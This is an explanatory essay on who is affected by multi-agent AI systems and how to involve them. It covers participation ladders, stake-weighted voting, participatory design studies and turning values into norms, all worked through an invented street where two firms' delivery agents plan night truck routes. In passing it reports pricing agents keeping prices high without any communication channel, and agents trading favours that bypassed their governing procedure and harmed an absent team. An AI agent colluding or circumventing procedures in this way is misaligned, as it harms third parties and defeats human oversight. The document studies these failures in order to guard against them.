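| Earlier delivery times | Shops' ordering agents | Staff who unload at 5 a.m. | Some of them |
| Warning of slow traffic | A navigation company's agent | Households on the next street, which gets the diverted cars | No |

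Neither firm intended to send cars down the next street, and neither would find out from its own records.

However, following outputs misses people who lose a service. If the joint plan drops a village from the delivery round, there is no output there to follow. The people making the list should therefore also ask who received something before and will not receive it now. They should visit the places where the trucks go, at the times the trucks are there, and talk to people whose work includes hearing complaints, such as the city's noise officer or the drivers' union. They can also ask each group they find whom else to add.

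Any cutoff that keeps the list short by excluding people with small losses should apply to the group's total loss as well as to each person's, because 10,000 people who lose 2 euros each lose more between them than the 50 residents do. The firms also need to add up their effects before applying the cutoff. Four trucks a night from each firm may fall below both firms' cutoffs, even though the eight trucks together keep people on the street awake.

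Attempts to trace who is affected will often stop at another company's agent. Firm A can't inspect the staffing company's agent, but it can make its contract conditional on the staffing company naming the groups its agent deals with. If the staffing company refuses, Firm A should record the gap in its list instead of leaving the row out.

A list of affected groups also goes out of date. In the pricing experiments, small changes to the wording of the instructions, or a different model, changed how much buyers paid, so a firm that changes either may also change who is worse off. The firm should review the list whenever it replaces a model, rewrites an agent's instructions, gives an agent new permissions or takes on a new partner. It should also review the list on a fixed date, because partners may change their own agents without telling anyone. A complaint from someone who isn't on the list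 is the clearest sign that it has failed. A list is also suspect if it includes only customers or stays the same while the partners change.

### How far up the ladder

In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation by how much power they give to citizens. She drew her examples mostly from American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, which the delivery example can illustrate:

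| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Invented version on the street |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The firms appoint two friendly residents to a board and cite it as proof of support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The firms offer a course on sleeping through noise |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The residents get a leaflet with the truck times |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The residents fill in a survey, which the firms may ignore |
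| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two residents sit on a planning board whose other eight members can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | No route takes effect until firms and residents agree |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | The residents hold most of the seats on the board that approves routes |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | The residents run the board and decide which routes the agents may use |

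The ladder is useful because firms can describe most of these arrangements as "involving the community", even though residents have no power to change the outcome below the sixth rung. It is less useful for choosing a rung. If residents had full control but received no payments, they would still have reason to refuse the shared depot, even though it is the better plan overall. Arnstein conceded that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and the ladder doesn't show how to divide power among residents who disagree.

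Ajmani and colleagues adapted the ladder to AI in their study of "secondary stakeholders", people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as those whose online posts become training data. The adapted ladder has only three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, which means being able to shape what comes of one's participation. Each rung requires the ones below it, because people can't consent to something they haven't been informed about.

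They interviewed twelve people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. A volunteer moderator of an online community, whom they call Sabrina, knew that companies were using her work to train language models. Her only options were to accept this or leave the community. Fiona, a paid moderator, had agreed to a job that the company described as slightly challenging. She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and she hadn't realised that her work was training an AI system. Falen, a data annotator, was much happier, partly because her employer let her swap any session she found too distressing for another.

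The practitioners were frustrated as well. They could explain a project to a room of farmers and change it in response, but they had no way to do this with the millions of people whose data made up a dataset. One wrote articles to inform the public, but felt the effort was hollow because she couldn't know whether the articles reached the people whose data she used.

Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and Ajmani and colleagues don't claim they do. They recruited partly through researchers' chat groups and advocacy mailing lists, so their interviewees probably knew more about AI than most people whose data companies use. If so, the lack of information is likely worse among those people. Sabrina's case shows that information may achieve little if people can't act on it, and a leaflet with truck times would leave the residents in much the same position. The study's definition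 fits the drivers whose past trips train the firms' agents better than it fits the residents, who have no influence.

### One vote each, or votes by stake

So far the residents have counted as one party that loses 15,000 euros a month. Suppose there are 300 of them. Fifty have bedrooms facing the street, and the night route costs each of them 320 euros a month. The other 250 live round the corner and gain 4 euros each, because fewer vans block their way by day. The losses come to 16,000 euros and the gains to 1,000, for the same net loss of 15,000 as before. All 300 vote on the night route.

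| Invented vote on the night route | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 250 | 50 | Approved |
| One vote per euro at stake | 1,000 | 16,000 | Rejected |

Equal votes are easy to count, and nobody has to prove anything to get one. They also express equal standing. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Kolodny's view that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." If my neighbour has two votes and I have one, she seems to have power over me. The article replies that people can still relate as equals under unequal weights when their stakes differ. It helps that the weights change with the decision, so the 250 would outweigh the fifty if the trucks moved round the corner.

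Brighouse and Fleurbaey want power to be proportional to stakes in every decision. Equal votes fit this principle when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a general election. When stakes are unequal, they argue, equal votes subject people with more at stake to the will of others who hardly care, which respects them poorly and gives them less control over their own lives. Angell and Huseby show that equal votes can leave everyone worse off. In their example, three voters consider three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one with equal votes, but if votes are weighted by stake, all three pass and each voter gets what matters most to her.

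Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a small theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that converts this into a contribution to the social good. In a vote between options x and y, each person's weight is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weights for x add up to the total gains from choosing x over y, and the weights against add up to the total losses. The vote therefore always selects the option with the higher total contribution to the social good. If f is measured in euros, the result is the second row of the table. Adding the firms' gain of 12,000 would still leave 13,000 in favour and 16,000 against.

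The function f can also give priority to people who are badly off. If f is the logarithm of monthly income, a loss of 320 euros counts a little more than twice as much for someone living on 1,600 euros a month as for someone living on 3,200. Angell and Huseby accept proportional weights but reject this addition because it builds one view of justice into the voting rule before people can vote on it. They also argue that it would treat a greatly affected person and a barely affected one as having equal stakes whenever they are equally well off. That would be a serious fault, but the theorem's formula avoids it by giving the barely affected person a small weight.

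Under weighted voting, the 250 can decide the matter only if the fifty are split 26 to 24 or closer, so in practice the 250 have almost no influence. Anyone who thinks a vote should give a person a real chance of affecting the outcome will find this hard to accept.

Equal votes sometimes reach the same result by accident. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that people with little at stake often don't vote, and on the invented street the night route fails if fewer than 50 of the 250 take part. AI agents could remove this protection, because if voting through an agent takes no time or effort, even people with only 4 euros at stake have enough reason to vote every time.

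Tanasoca's *Proportionality in its place* considers keeping equal votes and having people weigh one another's stakes in their own deliberation. For this to work on the street, at least 101 of the 250 would have to vote to give up their own 4 euros so that their neighbours don't lose 320. Some people would surely do that if someone told them about their neighbours' loss.

### When people misreport their stakes

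People have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if votes depend on them. If each of the 250 claimed a gain of 65 euros instead of 4, the night route would get 16,250 votes and win. The fifty could exaggerate too. Even honest answers in euros can mislead, because a rich resident may be willing to pay more for the same hour of sleep. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as the effect on how well a person's life goes, and they don't think strong feelings are enough to earn extra power. Angell and Huseby also deny that more money at stake always means a stronger interest. They concede that collecting the data may be difficult and intrude on people's privacy.

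The weights don't have to be exact. On the invented street, the fifty win whenever each of their votes counts for more than five of the others. The true ratio is 80 to 1, so nobody has to establish whether a resident loses 320 euros or 250. It's enough to know who has a bedroom facing the street, which a map shows. Brighouse and Fleurbaey care more about power rising with stakes than about exact proportion. They also explain that a vote is still necessary when the stakes are roughly known, because the size of someone's stake doesn't reveal which way she wants the decision to go.

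Another approach gives each person the same total amount of voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect her. Angell and Huseby attribute this scheme to Goodin and Tanasoca. They reject it as an ideal, since it leaves people who have many important interests with less say over each of them, but they allow that it might be easier to run. It makes exaggeration expensive, because a resident who spends everything on the trucks has nothing left for the next decision. (Quadratic schemes, in which each extra vote on the same matter costs more than the last, develop this idea further.)

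People may be misreporting if their claims jump when someone announces a vote, cluster just above the amount needed to win, or are unrelated to outside measurements, such as the noise level at a bedroom window.

### Children, future people and people nobody can reach

A two-year-old whose bedroom faces a noisy street loses sleep like anyone else but can't vote or fill in a survey. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply a more basic principle to such cases, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People represent themselves where they can. Otherwise their share of power goes to a trustee, who should be whoever is most likely to judge their interests correctly. For a child's sleep that is surely the parents, who would add the child's share to their own. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give parents extra votes on general political questions, because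 parents have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. A rule about what delivery agents may do in the city for the next twenty years is probably closer to a general political question than to a question about noise on one street.

Future people cannot take part in today's decisions, as Goodin observes. He considers giving them guardians, who would need to be able to identify their interests and be willing to act on them. On the street, the landlord of an empty flat might speak for next year's tenant. The landlord has some reason to object to the noise, because it lowers the rent, but may also accept money from the firms that the tenant would never see. A simpler protection is to give the agreement an end date. If it lapses after a year, whoever lives in the flat by then can help decide whether to renew it. This doesn't protect them against irreversible damage.

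Some residents of the street don't appear in any count. They may not read the language of the leaflet, may rent a room without a lease, or may have good reason to stay off official lists. If 20 of the 50 never answer and the count includes only the replies, the loss from the night route appears to fall from 16,000 euros to 9,600. That is less than the 13,000 euros the firms and the 250 gain together, so the night route appears worthwhile. Entering the missing 20 at their neighbours' average loss of 320 euros restores the correct total. This estimate may be somewhat off, but leaving them out counts their loss as zero, which is certainly wrong. The firms gain if these people stay missing, so someone else should look for them.

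## Running a participatory design process for a multi-agent system

In participatory design, the people a system will affect help make the decisions about it. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to researchers' projects with Scandinavian trade unions in the late 1970s. Automation was spreading from routine work to work that required training or craft, and the unions feared that computers would replace their members or make their jobs less skilled. The participatory designers wanted computer systems to be tools that skilled workers controlled, while researchers at the time mostly saw them as structures that workers had to fit into.

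Participatory design is based on two claims. The first is that workers have a democratic right to shape the technology that changes their work. The second is that designers and workers need to teach each other, because designers don't know how people really do the work and workers don't know what the technology could do. Elmqvist and colleagues add that workers who had influence over automation resisted it less. Less resistance isn't necessarily a good sign, though, because a process that merely soothed people might also produce it.

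The Scandinavian workers had strong unions and legal protections. The residents in the invented delivery example work for neither firm and can't strike. The firms can learn from workshops what residents know about their street, but workshops don't give residents the power that unions gave the workers. Someone else has to provide it, such as a city that refuses to permit a shared route without the residents' agreement.

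Elmqvist and colleagues concede that communities cannot realistically take part in training the largest AI models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. They see more room for participation in the systems people build on top of those models. In a multi-agent system, this layer includes each agent's instructions, permissions and connections to other agents, and these matter most on the invented street.

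### Deciding whether to use agents at all

Participation usually starts too late to affect this decision. Delgado and colleagues, whose work Elmqvist and colleagues summarise, analysed published research and interviewed practitioners. They found that most participation came after developers had made the core decisions about a system. This is like showing residents a finished route map and asking which side of the road the trucks should use.

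A better first meeting would compare several arrangements: human planners who phone each other, agents that each plan for one firm and make no agreements, agents that draft joint plans for people to sign, and agents that make agreements on their own. The residents can judge how each would affect their nights. The firms' engineers have to explain what each would save, and someone independent should check their figures. The shared depot is a single decision that two managers could probably make in one conversation, but agents are more useful for agreements that change every day, such as which firm's van takes a late parcel.

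People may also want nothing to do with the system or the process. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, accept that abstaining can be a form of participation. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, found a similar attitude when they studied how people want to influence the language models they use as research assistants. For two weeks, their 12 participants kept diaries about moments when a model's answer didn't fit the situation, recording what they had asked, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether it helped. In four workshops of about three hours each, they discussed what had been at stake and sketched ways to control the model, using pictures as metaphors and a kit of sliders, buttons and displays.

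The diaries recorded, for example, invented sources and mostly American material in response to a broad question about movements against slavery. Some participants sketched ways to adjust the model, such as a world map showing where an answer's material came from. Others wanted help using the model less, including a daily limit. Several groups considered not using the model a legitimate response, and several participants didn't always want to do the work of correcting it.

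All twelve participants used the model, came from the researchers' academic networks and could stop using it whenever they liked, whereas residents can't opt out of the trucks. If the firms record everyone who stays away as having no objection, they count a boycott as consent, so the process should let people put their refusal on record.

The diary carries over better. Arzberger and colleagues found that participants rarely stated their values, which became visible mostly when something went wrong. The firms would probably learn more from two weeks of residents' notes on what woke them, and when, than from asking them whether they value quiet. The notes would also give the firms a baseline for later comparison.

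### Recruiting and paying participants

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is an unusually well-documented example of participatory design. The researchers spent a year designing a matching algorithm with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to recipient organisations such as food pantries.

The charity's staff emailed their contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived, while checking for variety. The 23 participants were 3 staff, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Fifteen finished all the individual sessions. The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally had no experience of how the service worked, and that the charity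 had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lack of experience seems a weak reason to leave out the people with the most at stake, who can judge whether the food is useful to them without understanding dispatching. The researchers planned to look for ways to include them later.

On the invented street, a call for volunteers would favour people with free evenings and confidence. A random draw avoids this but can miss the people who matter most. Drawing 12 of the 300 residents at random has about an 11% chance of including none of the 50 whose bedrooms face the street. It's safer to reserve seats (say, six for the 50, three for the 250 round the corner, and three for night drivers and households on the next street) and draw at random within each group.

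Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour. On the street, paying twelve people 25 euros an hour for five two-hour sessions would cost 3,000 euros. The firms and residents together are 8,000 euros a month better off with the depot than with the night route, so the sessions would pay for themselves in under two weeks if they led to the depot. But the firms would be funding a process that might cost each of them 3,000 euros a month, so it would make sense for the city to charge them a fee and to choose and pay the participants itself.

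If participants get neither payment nor influence, their participation can amount to free labour for the firm. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Sloane and colleagues call this "participation washing", in which an organisation takes something from a community and gives it no power in return. Paying participants addresses only part of this criticism, because a firm can pay people well and still ignore them.

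A firm would also be wrong to present the agreement of twelve residents as the agreement of 300. But even one participant, such as the parent of a child with asthma, can reveal a harm that nobody had considered, and a survey can then establish how many households share it. Participation can also be much larger. Elmqvist and colleagues cite Nekoto and colleagues, who developed translation systems for over 30 African languages with contributors, some of whom had no formal training. But those contributors presumably wanted the translation systems, whereas the residents never asked for a delivery system.

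### Making the agents' interactions visible

People need to know what an agent is before they can judge one. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops for members of the public, with 8 and 6 participants, including priests, journalists, students and retirees. The workshops opened with a short introduction to AI and examples of its good and bad effects. Participants then completed stories about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They also built model agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper, and described how these agents might affect a community. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry and other sectors estimated when such agents might become possible and what they would require.

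Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. Researchers who explain AI to newcomers also influence what the newcomers will imagine. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more voices but meant that the people who had built the 14 models missed the discussion of whether the models could work. Turning the models into real systems remained an open problem. The street's organisers could avoid some of these problems by inviting the same residents back each time and having someone other than the firms give the introduction.

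Role play can show what happens when two agents bargain, which a Lego model can't do, although it can show what someone wants from one agent. In a hypothetical exercise, two residents play the firms' agents, each with a card showing only that firm's gains from the two plans. A third resident holds a card showing the street's losses and has to keep quiet. The players will probably settle on the night route within minutes, and everyone will see that they did so without malice. They can then replay the negotiation with a rule against night trips, or with the third resident allowed to speak.

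After the role play, the engineers should run the real agents with the instructions the firms intend to use. Agents can exchange messages far faster than people can read them. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people discuss ethical problems with AI agents. Its pilot testers disliked suddenly getting a lot of text and found long messages tiring, so the developers added delays around each message. For a negotiation between agents, a short summary of each proposal and its effect on each household would help. A summary can leave things out, so participants should also be able to read any run in full.

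One demonstration isn't enough, because language models can behave differently each time. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency planning, notes that this unpredictability makes it harder for participants to understand a system and help design it. If the agents choose the night route in one run out of ten, participants who watch five runs have a 59% chance of never seeing it. With thirty runs, the chance falls to about 4%. The engineers should do many runs beforehand and show participants the worst as well as typical ones.

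### Four choices about how agents interact

A participatory design process for a single AI system can focus on what the system does. With several agents, participants also have to help decide how the agents may interact.

| Choice | What participants can judge | What needs technical help |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents may talk to which | Which firms' plans they don't want combined without their knowledge | Whether agents can coordinate without a direct channel |
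| What agents may agree without a person | Which effects are serious enough for a person to decide | Whether agents can split a large agreement into small ones |
| What agents must disclose | What people need to know, when, and in which language | Whether records are complete, and whether publishing them helps firms collude |
| What stops the agents | How much harm is too much | What the trucks and parcels do when the agreement ends |

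Closing a communication channel between agents may achieve little, since the pricing agents kept prices high without one. Agents that do have a channel may use it in ways nobody intended. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents with separate goals and no explicit incentive to cooperate, and found that they frequently did each other favours anyway. Each agent acted within its permissions, but together their actions bypassed the procedure that should have governed them. Some favours did avoidable harm to an absent team.

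Rules that kept each agent to its own task worked better than rules that only redirected requests. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences also reduced harmful favours without ending all cooperation. The residents might therefore ask for a limit on what Firm A's agent can arrange, for example only its own parcels between six in the morning and ten at night. That would probably work better than telling the agent to refer night-time requests to the city.

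People often want a human to make the final decision. Almost all the participants in *WeBuildAI* were glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice of recipient. One staff member gave the example of knowing that somebody at a certain place loves peaches and that the people there make peach pies. But a person who has to approve 400 agreements a day will probably stop reading them, so participants have to decide which agreements need a person's approval. The residents might let agents reorder daytime stops, but require approval for more than two trucks on the street in one night. An engineer should then point out that the agents could send eight trucks without approval by making four separate agreements for two trucks each. The limit therefore has to apply to the street's total for the night, across both firms.

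Residents can say what they need to know, probably how many trucks are coming, at what hours, and whom to call. They may not realise that publishing detailed plans in advance could help the firms watch each other and collude. Truck totals for each street would give residents enough information without revealing the firms' prices or customers.

A stopping rule must also specify what happens after the agreement stops. The residents might decide to stop it after three nights above a certain noise level. But if each firm then sends its own trucks at night, the noise could get worse. The engineers need to build a safe fallback, such as daytime deliveries only, and show that it works.

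None of this gives the residents any power if the firms can ignore their answers. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to recent research on participatory AI and found that most of it informed or consulted people rather than sharing control with them. To guard against this, the firms can sign a page before the first session stating, for each of the four choices, whether participants decide, share the decision or only advise. A firm may have good reasons to keep some decisions to itself, but if residents will only advise on all four, they can find that out before they commit their time.

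### How the food charity's participants built an algorithm

412 Food Rescue had to weigh sending more food to needier areas against the longer drives this could mean for volunteers. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember places they had used recently.

Each participant first saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. It calculated a recipient's score by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. The model assumed that participants usually, but not always, prefer the recipient with the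 higher score. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and then pick the version that represented them better. Of 15 participants, ten picked the version learned from their choices and five picked their own rules.

What people seemed to value depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of day-to-day work. A firm could exploit this by choosing the method that gives the answer it wants. On the street, it would be better to use both methods and show residents where their answers differ.

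For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. Under this rule, the recipient in position *k* out of *m* receives *m* − *k* points from each voter, and the one with the most points comes first. The participants also said what share of the votes each group should have. On average, they gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since three staff shared 46% and six donors shared 11%, each staff member had about eight times as much influence as each donor.

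Participants justified the staff's share mostly by the staff's knowledge of the operation. Weighting votes by stake would instead give the most influence to the people who eat the food, who had no influence. Borda points also don't measure how much someone cares. With only two options, a Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so the residents of the invented street would still approve the night route by 250 to 50.

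Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated in 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
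| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more equally, sent more to poorer areas and shortened the drives, but we don't know whether volunteers would have signed up for those trips. The simulation also compared the algorithm with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm that experts designed on their own. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may have come from no longer following the dispatchers' habits. The shift towards poorer areas fits what the participants asked for, but a competent designer might have chosen it without them.

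There is better evidence that the process corrected mistaken beliefs. Staff commonly assumed that volunteers would put short drives first, but several volunteers' models showed otherwise. All participants said that including different groups improved their trust in the charity and the algorithm. Yet one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. Arguably this counts in favour of the process, because it gave her a more accurate view of the staff's priorities.

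### Testing, revising and staying involved

Participants' satisfaction is a poor test of the result. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design agents to represent their own preferences and tended to believe the agents did this well, but the agents' actual performance ranged from good to poor. The agents also gave more similar and more decisive answers than people did. People may trust a system too much because they helped build it.

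The residents should therefore test the agents on cases that nobody used during the design, such as a snowstorm that closes the depot or a third firm that wants its agent to join the agreement. They should write down what they expect before they see what the agents do. Where the results differ from what they expected, the group and the engineers have to decide whether to change the agents' instructions, their permissions or the original request. They should then repeat every earlier test, since fixing one case can break another.

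Even a good design may change after the design sessions end. A firm can replace the model behind its agent, reword the agent's instructions or bring in a new partner. If nobody tells the residents, they may not realize that the system is no longer the one they helped design.

One way to prevent this is a community steering body, a standing group that takes part in decisions about the system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a similar role for community stewards. These are often community organisations or delegates, who authorise how others may use participants' contributions and can pause parts of a system. On the invented street, the body would get notice of each planned change, have someone rerun the residents' tests, and be able to pause the agreement if a test fails. It would need money for its own engineer, or it would have to take the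 firms' word for the results.

A steering body can fail too. Its members may grow close to the firms or start deciding which neighbours get heard. Fixed terms and places filled by lot would help with both. It's a bad sign if the body never objects to anything, or learns about changes only by seeing the trucks behave differently. There is also a limit to how much work anyone should expect from residents, and the firms should test their agents whether or not the residents do. Arzberger and colleagues warn that asking people to correct AI systems can shift the burden onto those with little time for it, and hold that developers and deployers remain responsible for the harm their systems do.

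### Checking whether participation changed anything

The simplest check is a public log of every request, the decision it led to and the reason. For the delivery example, it might look like this:

| Invented request | Decision | Reason | How residents can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trucks between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | Accepted | The depot makes night trips unnecessary | Run 100 simulated negotiations and count night trips |
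| 1,333 euros a month from each firm | Partly accepted: 600 each | Higher rent at the depot than planned | See the lease and the payments |
| Electric vans | Refused for now | The current vans' lease runs for two more years | See the lease and ask again when it ends |
| A right to pause the agents | Refused | "Operational reasons" | Nothing to check |

A high share of accepted requests doesn't prove much, because a firm can accept ten requests for which it gives up nothing and refuse the one that matters. Readers of a log should look for decisions in which the firms gave something up, and for refusals whose reasons someone can check. By this standard, the last row is the worrying one.

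The city also can't tell from the log what the firms would have done anyway. To find out, it could ask them for a sealed copy of their intended plan before the first session. If that plan already includes the depot, the residents didn't change the route, although they may still have won the payments. (At 600 euros from each firm, these would more than cover the residents' loss of 1,000.) A firm could cheat by sealing a worse plan than the one it intended, so the city should also ask for dated drafts and the agents' actual instructions.

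Mushkani's participation ledger is a more formal version of such a log, in a format that software can read. It links people's contributions to changes in a system, and the changes to tests that anyone with access can repeat. Mushkani illustrates it with an AI tool that draws pictures of possible public spaces:

1. Participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A steward records the prompt and the complaint, together with the terms of consent, privacy and payment.
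2. The system's maintainers change a shared prompt template and an output rule so that pictures must include ramps and continuous paths. They record the change and link it to the complaint.
3. They attach a test, consisting of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined.
4. An evaluator runs the test on the current version, which passes, and the ledger records that the tool is in use.
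5. A later version fails the same test, and the ledger records the failure.
6. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses picture generation in that organisation until the maintainers fix the problem and the test passes again.
7. The people who contributed the test receive a "participation credit", which the organisation may convert into payment without revealing who they are.

Repeatable tests address changes made after participants leave, because a complaint from one workshop still applies to later versions. The credits address unpaid labour by recognising that people's contributions may be useful long after the session they were paid for. The voucher gives stewards something stronger than advice, provided the organisation has agreed to honour it.

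As of the 2026 proposal, nobody had reported using the ledger in a working public system. Mushkani had written a data format and checked that representative entries fitted it. This shows that software can represent the records, but not that the records give anyone more influence. Mushkani proposes testing real deployments by measuring whether an independent reviewer can trace a request to a change within a limited time, and whether vouchers affect what organisations release.

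Mushkani also looked for the relevant information in public documents from four participatory urban AI projects. Three described how they recruited people, but only one gave clear terms of payment. None fully documented which contribution led to which change. The projects may have kept better records privately. Still, Mushkani had co-written papers from three of them, so these were projects run by people who cared about participation.

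The ledger would have its own weaknesses. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later edits or deletions detectable. But this can't reveal a complaint that nobody entered, so residents should keep their own list of complaints and compare it with the ledger. A record of who objected could also expose a tenant to a hostile landlord, which is a reason to use pseudonyms. Credits might tempt people to submit trivial tests. Mushkani also worries that organisations will focus on filling in the fields instead of sharing power, and recommends independent oversight and reviews of the quality of participation.

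A voucher works only within an organisation that has adopted the ledger, which is also a problem when agents belong to different firms. If Firm A adopts it and Firm B doesn't, the residents can pause Firm A's agent, but Firm B's trucks can keep using the street at night. Both firms would have to write the residents' right to pause into their agreement, and both agents would have to obey it.

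## Turning people's values into rules for agents

A right to pause the agents is fairly easy to write into an agreement, but most of what residents ask for is vaguer. "Nights should be quiet" expresses a value, but an agent that plans truck routes can't act on it until someone decides when night begins, how much noise is too much and at whose home to measure it. Value specification means stating what people care about in a form that agents can follow and that can be checked. The result is usually a set of norms, or rules about what the agents in a system must, may or must not do.

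### From a wish to a norm

Residents and engineers first need a measure, something observable that goes up or down with what people care about. On the invented street, it could be the share of nights on which a microphone at a bedroom window records more than 45 decibels between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The firms might instead propose the average noise over the night. One truck at three in the morning may barely change that average, even if it wakes everyone, so the choice of measure can settle the dispute before anyone writes a rule.

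Agreeing on the name of a value doesn't help much. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both for the good of the community.

People may find it easier to judge cases than formulas. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a study with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Doctors mark whether the treatment in each patient case promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each of four principles of medical ethics, and a program then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. The study was still under way, so it isn't yet evidence that such formulas work. But residents could do something similar by marking forty recorded nights as acceptable or not, and the engineers could look for the measure that best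 matches their answers.

A norm has to name actions that an agent controls. A norm for the invented street might be "Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., no agent may book or agree to a truck journey through the street, except to deliver urgent medicine." *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) distinguishes norms that agents cannot break, because the system makes the forbidden action unavailable, from norms that agents can break at the risk of a penalty. If both firms book their trucks through one system, that system can refuse the forbidden journeys. Otherwise someone has to watch the street and fine firms that break the norm.

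The engineers then simulate the whole system under each candidate norm, including both firms' agents, the drivers and the customers, and score the results. Suppose they score quiet as 1 minus twice the share of noisy nights, and reliability as twice the share of parcels that arrive on time, minus 1. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Invented rule | Quiet in three runs | Mean | Reliability in three runs | Mean |
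|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.6, −0.4, −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Night ban | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |

Compared with having no rule, the ban cuts the share of nights that are too noisy from 80% to 25%, but it also cuts the share of parcels that arrive on time from 85% to 60%. The remaining noise presumably comes from other traffic. Three runs are enough to show that the ban reduces noise, since even the noisiest run with it is much quieter than the quietest run without it, but they are too few to show what happens in a rare snowstorm.

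Which rule is better depends on how much weight each value gets. If the two weights add up to 100%, the ban scores higher whenever quiet gets more than about 31%. How to set the weights when people disagree is a separate problem. The drop in reliability is a good reason to test more rules, such as a night ban combined with the shared depot, before anyone argues about weights.

### The formula for a norm's alignment

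The invented table simplifies a formal account by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021). *Value alignment* describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes where actions lead. In the paper's example, under a 20% income tax, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has 80% of it.

A value, in this account, is a set of preferences. For a given person and a given value, Prf(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the person prefers the later state *s′* to the earlier state *s*. The norm's alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over every step of every possible path through the world. Since there are usually too many paths to list, Sierra and colleagues sample *x* random paths of *l* steps each:

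Alignment = (sum of Prf(*s*, *s′*) over all steps of all sampled paths) / (*x* × *l*)

A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states the person prefers. The formula treats every step as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. This assumption would be a serious flaw on the street, because an agent that earns more from night routes will choose them far more often than the formula assumes. The simulation should therefore use the firms' real agents.

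Sierra and colleagues tried the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax that rises with the gain, and a tax of one third on every gain. They also wrote four formulas for the value "equality", ranging from strict equality of winnings to personal gain regardless of equality. When the player whose preferences counted always cooperated and the other chose at random, the rising tax ranked first under the strict formula and last under the selfish one. The selfish formula hardly describes equality, but the mathematics doesn't prevent a designer from calling it that.

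Montes and Sierra use a simpler formula. A function *f* scores each state of the world from −1 to 1 for a given value, and alignment is the expected score of the final state:

Alignment = E[*f*(final state)]

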